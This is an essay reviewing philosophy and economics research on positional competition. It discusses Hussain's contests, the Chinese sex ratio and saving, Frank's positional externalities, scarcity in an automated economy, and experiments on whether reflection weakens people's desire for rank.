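*Pitting People Against Each Other* (Hussain 2020) examines contests of the second kind. Hussain imagines a physics department with two junior professors. Under the old rules, each has a 50 percent chance of a permanent post, which she gets if her research is good enough, whatever the other does. The department then merges the two posts into one, which will go to whoever makes the more important contribution. Each still has a 50 percent chance, and the rules favour neither, but Hussain thinks the department now treats them worse. Every paper one publishes brings the other closer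 to failure, so each has a powerful reason to disregard what her work does to her colleague. He thinks this would be wrong even if they were close friends who never came to resent each other, because the rules would still give them that reason.

Hussain argues that scarcity doesn't make such rivalry unavoidable, though people often assume it does. In Hussain's example, two patients need the only available kidney, and a hospital could either hold a lottery or give the kidney to the winner of a tennis match. The kidney is equally scarce either way, but only the tennis match makes each patient try to defeat the other.

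Ordinary tennis has the same structure, so something else must explain why it's harmless. Hussain gives two conditions that make a contest more than a game. The contest decides who gets important goods that everyone involved has reason to want, and people aren't free to leave whenever they like. A casual tennis match meets neither condition. A labour market meets both if people depend on their jobs for health care and there are fewer jobs than applicants. Scrabble could also meet both, without any change to the moves. Hussain describes a married couple who start by playing Scrabble to decide who washes the dishes, and end up with a rule that the partner with the worse record will give up her career if they have children, with refusing to play counted as losing.

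He doesn't want to abolish competition for jobs. A country could stop making people compete for health care and college places, for example by admitting every student who reaches a fixed standard instead of the top few thousand. It could also lower the stakes by setting a minimum that losers can't fall below and limiting what winners can buy. Citizens could then compete for bigger houses and more lavish holidays without threatening one another's basic needs.

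Some readers will object that a fiercer contest might make everybody richer. Hussain replies that we shouldn't judge institutions mainly by how well off they make people, since a hiring scheme that barred women from positions of authority would be wrong even if it made everyone richer, women included. The comparison isn't very close, because that scheme marks women as inferior, whereas the physics department thinks equally well of both professors. A reflective person might accept some rivalry in return for large gains, though probably not if she could lose her medical care.

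Kendall argues in *The more the merrier* that Hussain's two-person examples make competition look lonelier than it often is. When four people compete, each can have some solidarity with each of the others. If there are two places, for instance, Ann can hope that she and Barb both get in. This weakens the objection for large contests, but Ann still needs two of the others to fail.

Hussain's conditions also apply to some contests for status. He mentions that a system of civic honours could make citizens compete for the social basis of their self-respect. Similarly, a teenager whose whole school ranks people by their clothes may be unable to leave and may stand to lose something important, even though nobody will go hungry. Her position is more like a job-seeker's than a tennis player's. So the defence of sport doesn't extend to rankings of wealth or popularity just because they also have winners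 and losers.

### Competition when nobody needs anything

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) imagines technology so advanced that human effort serves no practical purpose. Suits had argued that games would be everyone's main pursuit in such a world. One of his characters could order a house by telepathy but builds it by carpentry because that takes more skill. Hurka thinks Suits went too far in calling games the highest good, since many other activities seem just as valuable.

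According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Bostrom suggests sports and games, including climbing Everest, for people who want drama and the possibility of failure. A machine that could carry them to the summit wouldn't spoil the climb, just as helicopters don't spoil it now. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* reports his view that some kinds of competition, such as sport, have value in themselves and are worth preserving. He considers other kinds a failure of coordination, because if everyone agreed to stop, they would all have time for better things.

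One way to tell whether a contest is worth keeping is to ask whether the competitors would vote to abolish it for everyone. Job applicants who spend extra years in education only to keep up with one another probably would, but tennis players, including most of those who lose, would not.

People have clearly kept competing at games that machines play better. The Economist notes that interest in chess has grown since 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Computers can also comfortably beat people at e-sports, yet forecasters expected revenues there to grow by 20 percent a year and reach nearly $11 billion by 2032. The internet may have helped, since it made evenly matched opponents much easier to find at any hour. Continued competition fits Nguyen's account, on which people want a good struggle. It fits equally well with a lasting wish to outrank other people,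 which machines don't frustrate as long as people don't count them as rivals.

Astral Codex Ten's reviewer doubts that sport would survive a complete understanding of talent and training. If a computer could predict exactly how much each weightlifter could lift after a year on the perfect programme, there would be little point in watching them compete. And if people could buy new bodies, the richest competitor would win. Such predictions would spoil the contest for spectators and for anyone who hoped to be champion, but perhaps not for every competitor, since most people who run a marathon already know they won't win.

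A more serious threat is that people could buy better bodies, because rank in the sport would then depend on relative wealth. Building on Bostrom's suggestion of places where people could give up their advanced technology, the reviewer wonders whether they might compete there in randomly assigned bodies, without knowing the secrets of training. Someone who wanted a hard contest would have good reason to go, but someone who only wanted to finish ahead of everyone else would rather keep the better body.

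## The view that wanting rank stays rational while scarce goods go by rank

A house-buyer who wants a sea view just because she loves the sea still has to outbid other people for it, so her desire for relative wealth involves no mistake. If she knew more and understood herself better, she would only see more clearly why she has to keep up with other buyers' wealth.

### Ten bidders and three houses

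Suppose ten households want to live on a bay that has three houses to rent. Their incomes run from $50,000 to $140,000 in steps of $10,000, and each would pay up to 30 percent of its income. The owners raise the rent until only the three richest households are left, and those three move in. This happens just above $33,000, the most that the fourth-richest household, with an income of $110,000, would pay.

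Now everyone's income doubles. The fourth-richest household can offer $66,000, so the rent rises to just above that. Factories can make more goods, so all ten households can buy more of them, but the same three still live on the bay and the other seven still live inland.

If instead only the household on $110,000 gets a raise, to $125,000, it overtakes the household on $120,000 and gets its house. The rent rises to just over $36,000, so the two richest households pay $3,000 more for the view they already had. A household that wants to live by the sea should therefore hope for a raise that its rivals don't get. It has no reason to prefer being richest to being third-richest, although from the outside its hope looks like a superiority desire.

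Places at good schools can go by rank, as houses on the bay do. Where children attend the nearest school, parents compete for houses near the good schools, and a family whose income falls behind that of other families may end up with a worse school even if it is richer than it was ten years ago.

### Saving to marry well

Markets don't allocate everything that people compete for. In *Social Norms, Savings Behavior, and Growth*, Cole, Mailath and Postlewaite (1991) give the examples of a good seat in church, a respectful audience and the most attractive marriage partner. They wanted to explain why people save more in some countries than in others without assuming that people's basic desires differ between countries, and nobody in their model cares about rank for its own sake.

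The model concerns marriage. All the men agree on how desirable each woman is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the women like men who can provide more to consume. Parents decide how much of their income to consume and how much to leave to their son. (They take no interest in their daughter's future, which is a large simplification.) In a version with two generations, a father tries to maximize

*u*(*c*₀) + *βu*(*c*₁) + *βj*

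where *c*₀ is what he consumes, *c*₁ is what his son and daughter-in-law will consume, *j* is her desirability, and *β* is the weight he gives to his son's welfare.

Suppose all the fathers start out equally rich. If they all left the same amount, any one of them could put his son ahead of every rival by leaving slightly more. So the bequests spread out until no father could do better by copying another, which means they all end up equally well off. The father whose son marries the woman at 0 has nothing to gain by saving extra, so he consumes as much as he would if wealth had no effect on marriage. The father whose son marries the woman at 1 is no better off, because the consumption he gives up to save more exactly offsets the benefit of the better match.

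If a lottery paired the sons with the women instead, no father would need to save extra, and each could expect a match of ½ on average. Every father would be better off by *β*/2. The women would be worse off, because they would marry men with smaller inheritances.

In the version with many generations, no family ever changes rank, yet almost all of them save more than they would if marriage didn't depend on wealth. They also tend to save more when fortunes are close together, because a small addition to a bequest then overtakes more rivals. Pearson predicted rivalry among near-equals in Rawls's just society, and this gives a reason other than envy to expect it.

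Cole and colleagues then describe a society with the same people but a different custom, which they call aristocratic. A son inherits his father's rank and marries the woman who corresponds to it. If he marries anyone else, his descendants drop to the bottom for good. A woman will usually turn down a rich suitor of low rank, since her son would lose his place. Wealth can no longer buy a better match, so families save only for consumption. This custom can last only if people care a great deal about their descendants and the poorest families can't save enough to tempt anyone to break it.

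The aristocratic society is unattractive because it ends the competition by fixing everyone's rank at birth. But it shows that people with the same basic desires may compete hard for relative wealth under one custom and not at all under another.

The model explains less when Cole and colleagues apply it to the very rich. They ask why Donald Trump, then a property developer, kept working long days and taking enormous risks when he seemed to have more money than he could spend. They answer that everyone would like to be the richest person in the world. That sounds like a desire for rank for its own sake, which they had set out to avoid assuming.

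### Sons and savings in China

Something like this competition seems to have taken place in China. Many parents preferred sons, the state limited how many children they could have, and cheap ultrasound let them learn the sex of a fetus and abort girls. In 1980, 106 boys were born for every 100 girls, about the natural ratio. By 2007 the estimate was 124. Between 1990 and 2007, household saving rose from 16 to 30 percent of disposable income. Wei and Zhang (2011) argue in *The Competitive Saving Motive* that the shortage of women caused much of this rise, because parents saved to help their sons find wives.

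Two trends rising together are weak evidence that one causes the other, so Wei and Zhang compared families. Parents of sons might save more than parents of daughters for many reasons, but if they are competing for brides, they should save most where women are scarcest. Wei and Zhang used a 2002 survey of 122 rural counties and 70 cities, and looked at couples with one child where the mother was under 40. They allowed for differences in income, education, health and local inequality.

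Among the 580 rural families with a son, those in places with more boys per girl saved more. An increase in the local ratio from 1.05 to 1.14, about the average change between 1990 and 2007, was associated with a saving rate 12 percentage points higher. Among the 326 rural families with a daughter, saving had no detectable relation to the ratio. This counts against many other explanations. For example, if places with more boys also had worse pensions, parents of daughters there should have saved more too.

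In the cities, parents of daughters did save more where boys outnumbered girls. Wei and Zhang suggest that parents of sons bid up housing prices, so everyone had to save more to buy a home. Housing did cost about 7 percent more in cities with ten more boys per hundred girls. Still, the urban figures can't rule out other local causes as the rural ones can.

Wealth also seems to have helped sons marry. Rural families in brick, stone or concrete houses were less likely to have an unmarried adult son at home than those in houses of mud or similar materials. There was no such difference for daughters. In 26 villages in Guizhou province, grooms' families saved as much as half their income in the year before a wedding. The median wedding there cost the groom's family more than eight times the average yearly income per person.

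To estimate the effect on the whole country, Wei and Zhang compared provinces between 1980 and 2007. Their simplest comparison implies that the growing shortage of women raised the saving rate by about 2.5 percentage points. They think errors in the population figures make this estimate too low, so they made a second one using only the differences in sex ratios predicted by provincial fines for having too many children. It was 9.7 points, or about 60 percent of the actual rise. The second estimate is right only if the fines had no other effect on saving. The fines might also have led parents to save more for old age by leaving them with fewer children to rely on, although Wei and Zhang found that birth rates didn't predict saving in a smaller sample.

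Wei (2018) points out in *The Competitive Saving Motive in China* that the sex ratio determines how many men stay single, however much their parents save, and concludes that the extra saving was socially inefficient. The earlier article is more cautious about this conclusion, because women gain when their husbands have more savings. Wei adds that the shortage of women may have raised China's economic growth by as much as two percentage points a year, as parents of sons worked more and people started more businesses. That growth need not have made people better off, since they gave up leisure and consumption for it and just as many men remained single.

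### Races that leave everyone in the same place

When one family overtakes another, the second loses something even if nobody meant to harm it. Frank (2008) calls such a loss a positional externality in *Should public policy respond to positional externalities?* In Frank's example, some job applicants start wearing expensive tailored suits. The others then become less likely to impress the interviewer, although their own suits are as good as before.

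Suppose Vera and Tom apply for a job worth 10 units to whoever gets it, and a tailored suit costs 2 units. If they dress equally well, each has an even chance. If only one wears a tailored suit, that person gets the job four times out of five.

| | Tom keeps his old suit | Tom buys a new one |
|---|---|---|
| **Vera keeps her old suit** | Vera 5, Tom 5 | Vera 2, Tom 6 |
| **Vera buys a new one** | Vera 6, Tom 2 | Vera 3, Tom 3 |

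Vera and Tom each do better by buying a new suit, whatever the other does. So they both buy one, and neither gains an advantage over the other. Each can expect 3 units, instead of the 5 they could expect if neither had bought one. Both would welcome a rule that made everyone wear a plain uniform to interviews.

Frank argues in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (2005) that these arms races arise because people care more about relative position in some areas than in others. If interviewers see suits but not bank balances, applicants will spend too much on suits and save too little. In China the distortion led to too much saving instead, because a bride's family cared more about whether the groom had a house than about how he dressed.

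*Are Positional Externalities Different?* argues that many people who get overtaken suffer large economic costs as well as bad feelings, and can do little to avoid them. Learning not to mind, as some readers will feel they should, would not remove the economic costs. If Tom loses a job to someone in a better suit, he loses the salary even if he feels no envy.

Stopping the race wouldn't necessarily benefit everybody. Vera and Tom would both gain because they start out equal. But *Cardinal Sins?* shows that when people differ in income and spend to keep up with one another, the arrangement with the greatest total welfare can leave the rich worse off than the race did. It compares the rich to the owners of a factory that pollutes a river, who may lose when the factory has to stop polluting, even though the people downstream gain.

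### What reflection would leave in place

Reflection gives people a reason to abandon a means only when it doesn't work. It could rid Adam Smith's poor man's son of his desire for a palace, because he wrongly thought a palace would bring him ease. But a Chinese father who builds a brick house so that his son can marry may be right about what the house will do, and he would probably go on saving even if he knew everything about the local marriage market.

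The father still has reason to save after he learns that saving is futile for all the families taken together, because it isn't futile for him. Likewise, however long Vera studies the table, she will still see that she does better with the suit.

What an idealized person would want therefore depends on where we imagine her living. Railton's fully informed adviser would tell parents to save if they lived in a county with too few women, and to save less if women were as numerous as men. Given the choice, the same parents might well prefer their son to grow up in the county where they didn't have to compete. These answers don't conflict, and the parents' basic desires are the same throughout. We learn little from the claim that the desire for relative wealth "survives reflection" unless we know which of these situations it refers to.

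It also matters whether we imagine people reflecting alone or together, because they can reach different conclusions without making an error in either case. If each parent reflects while the others carry on as before, each will want to save at least as much as the neighbours. If they could all reflect at once and make an agreement they trusted, they would want to save less, since they could do so and keep the same places in the ranking.

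Epicurus would have suggested another way out, to stop wanting the things that rank brings. That is good advice about luxuries such as sea views, but it is much harder to follow when medical care, a decent school or the chance of a family depends on rank.

This argument defends wanting rank only as a means to scarce goods, but people who have needed to stay ahead for thirty years may come to value being ahead for its own sake. Institutions that ration goods by rank could therefore produce terminal desires for rank, which might outlast the institutions.

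### Freiman's reply

Freiman (2013), in *Priority and position*, thinks philosophers have greatly exaggerated how many goods work like the houses on the bay. He argues against the claim that society should hold back the best-educated and the richest because this is the only way to help those with less. He proposes that a good is positional only if producing more of it can't make it more valuable to the people who have least while their place in the distribution stays the same.

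Apples fail this test. A rich shopper can outbid a poor one for the last apples at the market today, but farmers can grow more. Freiman thinks the same is true of education when people value it as a route to jobs. In his example, Donna, who has a doctorate, beats Mary, who has a master's degree, to a post at a research institute. There she finds a cure for cancer, gets new funding, and hires Mary for a better job than the one Mary lost. Mary is still less educated than Donna, but her degree is now worth more because Donna's education created jobs.

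Most people with doctorates don't cure cancer, so Freiman also estimates the economic effect of schooling in general. According to research he cites, an extra year of schooling raises a country's growth by 0.58 percentage points a year. If growth fell by that much, from 3 to 2.42 percent, a worker who started on $20,000 would earn nearly $400,000 less over a fifty-year career. He adds that equalizing education wouldn't end the competition for credentials. Employers would still need some way to choose between applicants, who would try to stand out through chess, theatre or sport, which probably do less for the economy.

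This is a strong argument against keeping Donna out of graduate school, but it doesn't show that Mary has no reason to want to rank above her. Mary needs a job this year, and if only one is open, she gets it by being the better candidate. Freiman himself says that the supply of any good is fixed at a given moment, and that whether growth helps people soon enough depends on the facts. Growth makes losing less harmful, which weakens but doesn't remove Mary's reason to compete with Donna.

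His test is more useful for telling which races growth could end. Doubling the number of apples helps everyone who likes apples but, as Freiman points out, doubling everybody's votes gives nobody more political power. Houses on the bay are like votes if there is no room to build more. Brides in China were like votes too, since saving more in 2002 could not increase the number of women born twenty years earlier.

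### What a rich, automated economy would still ration

If machines one day make almost everything and material goods cost next to nothing, further economic growth could achieve little more. Some goods would still be scarce, and people who wanted them might still have to compete for them.

Land, especially on the coast, is the most obvious scarce good. Machines might build artificial islands or fast trains to emptier shores, and someone who only wants to hear the waves might be happy with either. Someone who wants to live in the center of a city where millions of others also want to live would have fewer substitutes.

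The amount of human service people can receive is limited by the hours people work. If people work for one another for an average of 20 hours a week, they receive an average of 20 hours of service, however productive the machines are. Anyone who receives 200 hours uses up the share of ten people. Demand for such service could well grow. Once machine-made furniture costs nothing, owning it no longer shows that someone is rich, so people who care about status would turn to handmade chairs, human waiters and private tutors. Some people might then still have paid work even if machines could do every job, because customers would be paying to have a human do it.

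Attention works the same way. If everyone spends three hours a day watching or listening to other people, the average person gets three hours of attention. A performer who gets three million hours takes the share of a million people. Machines could listen to everybody at any time, so attention would stay scarce only for those who want another person to be interested in them.

Political influence is scarce for a different reason. One person's influence over a decision leaves less for everyone else, but a law can divide influence equally, which no law can do with the view from the best house on the bay. Money can still buy influence in spite of the law. If a few people owned most of the machines, others might have everything they needed to live well and still have little say in how their country was run. They would then have good reason to care about relative wealth, though mainly to avoid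 falling far behind, which is closer to a parity desire than to a wish to be on top.

Abundance should make this competition less serious in one respect. Hussain objected to contests in which losers go without things they need, but in a rich enough society that shared its wealth, the losers would still have housing and medical care. They could also drop out more easily, as a tennis player can.

Yet the results of Cole and colleagues suggest that people might compete *harder*. If the value of an extra dollar to a person falls by more than half whenever her consumption doubles, then giving up a tenth of her consumption hurts less the richer she is, while a better marriage is worth as much to her as before. Competition for partners would then intensify as the economy grows. Eventually, of any two families, either the poorer one would save almost all it has or the richer one would pull further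 and further ahead.

Something similar could happen on the bay, where the ten households would pay only 30 percent of their incomes for a house because they needed the rest for other things. If everything else became nearly free, they might be willing to pay 90 percent. At their original incomes, this would raise the rent from $33,000 to about $99,000, but the same three households would still get the houses.

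## Experiments on whether thinking harder weakens concern for rank

A father who saves so that his son can marry may be right to care how his wealth compares with his neighbours', and further thought need not change his mind. But many people care about their rank even when it brings them nothing else. Experiments can help show whether thinking harder would weaken that concern.

No experiment can observe idealized reflection, because nobody has learned all the relevant facts, heard every argument and understood herself completely. Researchers can supply only one part of it at a time. They can show people the alternatives side by side, let them concentrate, have them picture something vividly, as Brandt's test requires, or tell them a fact they didn't know. The usual surveys show people two societies side by side but don't otherwise prompt reflection, so they mostly measure how common concern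 for rank is among people who have given it little thought.

### How many people choose rank over income

According to Harvard Magazine, Solnick and Hemenway asked 257 students, staff and faculty members at Harvard's School of Public Health twelve questions. On income, 48 percent preferred to have half as much money as long as it was more than other people had. In another of their surveys, the share depended on the amounts. There, 33 percent would rather earn $50,000 and be ahead than $100,000 and be behind, but 48 percent made the equivalent choice when Solnick and Hemenway multiplied every figure by four.

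The most likely explanation is that dropping from $400,000 to $200,000 hurts less than dropping from $100,000 to $50,000. People may care about rank equally in both cases but find it easier to give up income for rank when incomes are higher. If so, the share who choose rank could rise as a society gets richer, even if nobody's desires change.

Concern for rank also depends on what people are comparing. *Mea Culpa*, a blog post that collects results from several of these surveys, reports that people care most about being ahead of others in areas such as looks and intelligence, and least in areas such as vacation time, health and safety. Looks and intelligence help people compete for partners and jobs, so some respondents may have wanted to be ahead in them only for that reason. *How much do we care about absolute versus relative income and consumption*, a survey experiment by Alpizar, found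 a less sharp contrast. Respondents cared somewhat about their relative position even in vacations and insurance, and they also cared about the absolute quality of their cars and houses.

People who want to be ahead of others may not want to be far ahead. The University of Vermont, where Solnick teaches, summarized a later survey of hers as "Just ahead of the Joneses".

*Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* argues that all these answers depend on how researchers build the survey and how much respondents know, and that people's actual choices show that they are interested in real income. If better-informed respondents chose rank less often, they may just have understood the question better, without wanting rank any less. A respondent who grasps that prices are the same in both societies has less reason to fear that richer people will outbid her, so her answer can change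 while her desires stay the same. Actual choices are ambiguous too. Someone who moves to an expensive city for a higher salary becomes richer than her old friends and perhaps poorer than her new neighbours, and her decision doesn't reveal which of them she compares herself with.

### Judging one outcome or comparing two

Survey respondents see two societies at once, but in life people often react to a single outcome, and they seem to care more about rank when they do. Bazerman, Loewenstein and White (1992), in *Reversals of Preference in Allocation Decisions*, asked people to imagine a dispute with a neighbour over money. One settlement gave them $600 and the neighbour $800, while the other gave each of them $500. When people saw both settlements together, 75 percent preferred the first. When they rated each settlement separately, 71 percent rated the equal one higher.

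So people gave less weight to the neighbour's payoff once they could compare two settlements. However, the settlement they liked better in isolation only kept them from falling behind the neighbour and did not put them ahead. The experiment therefore suggests that comparing options weakens a desire for parity, or perhaps a sense of fairness. It did not test whether comparison also weakens a desire for superiority.

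The psychologist Christopher Hsee (1996) proposed the evaluability hypothesis, which is that some features of an option are hard to judge without something to compare them with. In one of his examples, a buyer who sees only one second-hand dictionary can tell that its cover is torn, but may not know whether 20,000 entries is a lot. The number starts to matter when she sees it next to a dictionary with 10,000 entries. Similarly, it is hard to say whether a $600 settlement is good, but easy to see that it is less than $800. But $600 is plainly the better sum when it is seen next to the $500 settlement.

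On this explanation, people who judge a single outcome use the neighbour's payoff partly to tell whether they have done well, and they may have little desire to match him. If so, a better way to judge their own payoff would remove much of their apparent concern with rank, and they would have no reason to regret losing it.

*Explaining how preferences change across joint versus separate evaluation* (Bazerman 1999) weighs three competing explanations of such shifts. Bazerman has elsewhere defended the explanation that people judge a single option by what they want, but compare options by what they think they should want. On this explanation, someone offered $600 while her neighbour gets $800 feels slighted, but when she sees that avoiding the slight would cost her $100, she decides that it would be childish to mind. Unlike in Hsee's explanation, she still wants parity and has only decided not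 to act on that desire.

Amos Tversky and Dale Griffin ran a test that helps to separate the effect of comparing two options from the effect of choosing between them. They described jobs at two magazines to each student. The first paid $35,000, but colleagues with the same training earned $38,000. The second paid $33,000, while colleagues earned $30,000. About half of the students said which job they would take, and 84 percent chose the first. The others said where they would be happier, and 62 percent picked the second.

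Tversky and Griffin, in *Endowment and Contrast Effects in Judgements of Well-being*, explain such results by two opposing effects. A wonderful holiday leaves a happy memory, which they call its endowment effect, but makes later holidays look dull by contrast. Other people's pay works mainly by contrast, since a colleague's $38,000 makes a salary of $35,000 look small without adding anything to it. The students who thought about happiness seem to have given the contrast more weight than the students who chose.

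Everyone saw both jobs, so comparing them side by side can't alone explain why concern with rank shrank when students had to choose a job but remained when they predicted their feelings. The study was small, with about thirty students in each group. Because the groups contained different people, we can't tell how many students would have taken one job while expecting to be happier in the other.

### Which judgement deserves to be called reflective

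Comparing the two settlements seems more reflective because it involves more information. A person who likes the equal settlement may not have noticed that it costs her $100 and her neighbour $300. If she changes her mind when she sees the other settlement, she resembles Yudkowsky's friend who asked for orange juice, and she would probably say afterwards that she had overlooked something.

On the other hand, people compare job offers for a few days and then work in one of the jobs for years. At the first magazine, a writer would see her better-paid colleagues every morning, and she would soon stop thinking about the offer she turned down. Comparing the offers makes the extra $2,000 stand out, but she might hardly notice it once she was spending it. Judging the job by itself might therefore give her a better idea of what it would be like.

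Railton's fully informed adviser would know what it is like to work in each job, including how much the comparison with colleagues hurts and whether the hurt wears off, and would compare the two jobs with that knowledge. Neither experiment gave participants that much information. They either reacted to one outcome without knowing the alternative, or compared two outcomes without having lived with either.

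Taking the job in which one expects to be less happy also isn't obviously a mistake. A person might value what the extra money could pay for, such as a child's lessons or a parent's care, more than her own contentment at work. Or she might not have considered her contentment. To find out which, researchers could ask each person both questions, show her that her answers conflict, and ask which one she stands by after thinking it over. This would apply Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium to her ambitions. If most people stood by the higher salary, that would be much better evidence than the choices alone that reflection weakens concern for rank.

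### Comparisons that people take back

People can discount comparisons that they notice are uninformative. In *When comparisons arise*, Gilbert, Giesler and Morris (1995) tested whether people avoid such comparisons or make them and then undo them. In one study, students watched another person do very well or very badly at the difficult task of judging from photographs which people had schizophrenia. The researchers had already explained that this person had received special help or misleading advice, so her score was no guide to anyone else's ability. The students then tried the task themselves and rated their ability. Some had to keep a long number in mind at the same time.

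Students who were busy remembering the number thought less of their own ability after watching the good performance than after watching the bad one, but students who could concentrate did not. Gilbert and colleagues conclude that people compare themselves with others spontaneously, even when they know they shouldn't, and quickly undo the comparison if they can. This gives some support to the expectation that reflection weakens concern for rank, because thinking removed the effect of a comparison within minutes.

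Beer, Chester and Hughes, in *Social threat and cognitive load magnify self-enhancement and attenuate self-deprecation*, found that distraction can also make people think too well of themselves. Participants compared their personalities and prospects with other people's, and they rated themselves more favourably when they were distracted or when the researchers had threatened their self-esteem. Free attention therefore seems to make people's beliefs about their rank more accurate, whether they would otherwise rank themselves too high or too low.

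But more accurate beliefs about rank need not weaken the desire for it. Someone who discovers that she is only an average driver may accept it, or she may book lessons to improve. The students in Gilbert and colleagues' experiment compared themselves with someone whose score was irrelevant by design, so they could dismiss it without giving up any ambition. A worker whose colleague earns more for the same job can't dismiss the comparison so easily, and thinking about it at length may give her more reasons to mind.

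### Imagining one's own death

People who come close to dying often report that money and possessions have come to seem empty. Cozzolino, Staples and colleagues (2004), in *Greed, Death, and Values*, tried to produce a small version of this change in the laboratory. They ran three studies with psychology students at California State University, Sacramento. Students first rated how much they cared about money, fame and looks, and how much they cared about self-acceptance, friendship and community. The researchers called those who cared more about the first set extrinsic.

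In the first study, 48 students read one of two stories and imagined that it was happening to them. In one story, they woke in a burning apartment on the twentieth floor, tried the door and the window, and realized they were about to die. These students then described what they had felt, how they would handle their last moments, the life they had led until then, and how their family would react. The other students read about a pleasant day out with a relative and answered similar questions.

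Each student then found an envelope of 20 raffle tickets for a $100 gift certificate. A note invited her to take as many as she liked and leave the rest for later participants. Among students who had read about the pleasant day out, extrinsic students took more tickets than the others. This difference disappeared among students who had read about the fire, because strongly extrinsic students in that group took about 2.6 fewer tickets than similar students who had read about the day out.

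The fire may simply have upset them. In the second study, all 56 students read about the fire, but only some answered the questions about their lives and families. The rest answered unrelated ones, such as how to improve the typography. Extrinsic students took about three fewer tickets if they had answered the questions about their lives, a difference that just missed statistical significance. So the change probably depended on students thinking about their own lives as well as reading the disturbing story.

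In the third study, 90 students either imagined the fire and answered the questions about it, described their thoughts and feelings about their own death in general, or wrote about their favourite music. Extrinsic students who imagined the fire took about 3.5 fewer tickets than those who wrote about death in general. Students who imagined the fire wrote more about their past lives, their regrets and other people, while those who wrote about death in general wrote more about pain, religion and the fact that everything dies.

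Cozzolino and colleagues conclude that abstract thoughts of death make extrinsic people greedier and concrete ones make them less greedy. Their results support only part of this, because the two kinds of thinking differed in their effects but neither differed clearly from writing about music. The difference between them is still a difficulty for any account of idealized reflection that specifies only which facts a person should know. All the students knew that they would die, but how they thought about it affected how much they took.

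Reflection did not make everyone more generous. In all three studies, students who cared least about money and fame took slightly more tickets after imagining the fire. None of these increases was statistically significant, but Cozzolino and colleagues still suggest that thinking about death may weaken people's commitment to whatever values they had before. If they are right, both groups may only have become less sure of their values, and the experiment doesn't show that extrinsic students discovered what really mattered.

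Taking raffle tickets is also an imprecise measure of the desire for rank. A student's chance of winning depends on how many tickets she has compared with everyone else, so a ticket resembles a degree on the job market. But someone who only wants the $100 has the same reason to take several. The link to status comes mainly from the questionnaire, in which students rated how much they wanted fame, admiration and money. The researchers also counted the tickets about half an hour after the study began, so a student who took fewer while thinking about her family may have been just as competitive as before by the following week.

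### Learning what colleagues earn

More information about one's own rank seems to have the opposite effect. In 2008 the *Sacramento Bee* newspaper put the salaries of all California state employees on a searchable website. For *Inequality at Work*, Card, Mas and colleagues (2011) emailed a random selection of employees at three University of California campuses to tell them about the website, then surveyed all employees there a few days later. They analysed answers from 6,411 people, who earned about $67,000 on average and were mostly administrative, medical or support staff.

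The email raised the share of people who had used the site from 19 percent to almost half. Of those it prompted to look, 87 percent checked the pay of colleagues in their own department. Among people who earned less than the median for their department and type of job, the email lowered satisfaction by about a tenth of a standard deviation. It also raised the share of this group who were very likely to look for another job by 4.3 percentage points, or about a fifth. People above the median reported no significant change.

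These figures probably understate how much the news affected those who read it, because the email persuaded only about 28% of people to use the site. If the email affected no one else, its effect on that group was about 3.6 times as large. Their satisfaction would have fallen by more than a third of a standard deviation, and the share seriously planning to leave would have risen by about 15 percentage points. But people who look up their colleagues' pay may be those who care most about pay.

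Card and colleagues write a worker's satisfaction as

*S* = *u*(*w*) + *v*(*w* − *m*)

where *w* is her own pay, *m* is the typical pay of her colleagues, *u* is what she gets from her own pay and *v* is what she gets from the comparison. The email didn't change anyone's pay, so any change in satisfaction had to come from *v*. If people enjoyed being ahead as much as they disliked being behind, *v* would rise steadily as *w* − *m* increased, and those above the median would have gained what those below it lost. Instead *v* was negative for low earners and roughly zero for everybody else, which is what we would expect if people have a parity desire and no superiority desire.

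A worker's salary rank also predicted her reaction better than the dollar gap did. When Card and colleagues included both in the same analysis, only rank had a significant effect. The effect came almost entirely from the lowest-paid quarter of each department, and people just below the median hardly reacted.

News about colleagues' pay might also matter to someone who cares only about her own income, because she could treat high salaries around her as a sign that she will earn more later. She should then be pleased to learn that her colleagues earn more than she does, and disappointed to learn that they earn less. The low earners reacted the opposite way, though Card and colleagues point out that a worker might expect a raise and still dislike having to fight for it.

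They also checked whether an email about "pay inequality" might by itself have upset low earners. Some employees at the Los Angeles campus received a similar email about a website that listed only top administrators' salaries. This email had no detectable effect on low earners.

The results don't fully rule out a desire for superiority. High earners may already have known roughly where they stood, in which case they would have learned little from the website. When Card and colleagues compared faculty members with others across the whole campus instead of within a department, those above the median did become more satisfied. Professors may care less about out-earning colleagues in their department than about their standing in the university. Anderson and Hildreth's students also felt somewhat better when others rated them above the rest of their group, so people do enjoy being ahead in some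 settings.

We also don't know that low earners wanted rank as such. The satisfaction measure combined answers about pay, the job and whether the employer had set the respondent's pay fairly in relation to colleagues. If a department pays two people differently for the same work, the lower earner has a complaint that doesn't depend on wanting to match or outdo the other. Rawls would call her feeling resentment, and we have no reason to expect resentment of a real injustice to disappear on reflection.

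### Norway puts its tax records online

A much larger change in what people knew came in 2001, when Norwegian newspapers put the country's tax records online. The records had long been public, but finding out what a neighbour earned had taken some trouble. Now anybody could look up anybody else in seconds. Perez-Truglia (2020), in *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being*, used surveys from 1985 to 2013 to study how this affected people's happiness. Richer Norwegians were already happier on average than poorer ones, and after the change the gap in happiness grew by 29 percent and the gap in life satisfaction by 21 percent.

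Something else could have changed around 2001, so Perez-Truglia also compared people who were more and less likely to have internet access. Only those who could search the records easily should have reacted strongly to them.

These results cover a whole country and more than a decade, so the complaint that experiments capture only a passing mood does not apply to them. But they are harder to interpret than the Californian ones. A happiness gap between rich and poor can grow because the poor become less happy, because the rich become happier, or both, and only a rise in happiness among the rich would suggest that people enjoy being ahead. Norwegians also found out what their neighbours earned at the same time as they knew their neighbours could find out what they earned. A rich man might have been happier because he learned that he was rich, or because he thought everyone else had learned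 it. Bottan and colleagues' finding that Americans care far more about looking rich than about being relatively rich makes the second explanation plausible.

The Californian experiment avoids this problem. The website showed everyone's salary, whether or not they had received the email, so people in both groups were equally likely to have their pay looked up by colleagues. The groups differed only in what they had been prompted to find out, so the low earners must have reacted to what they themselves learned.

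### Making sense of the conflict

Attention and side-by-side comparison seem to reduce people's concern with rank, while learning their own rank seems to bring it out. These findings conflict less than they appear to, because Bazerman and colleagues measured which outcome people preferred, while Card and colleagues measured how people felt about the one they had. A woman who learns that she is the worst-paid person in her department may be miserable about it and still, on reflection, turn down a job where she would earn less but rank higher. Learning her rank would have made her feelings more sensitive to rank without changing her considered choice.

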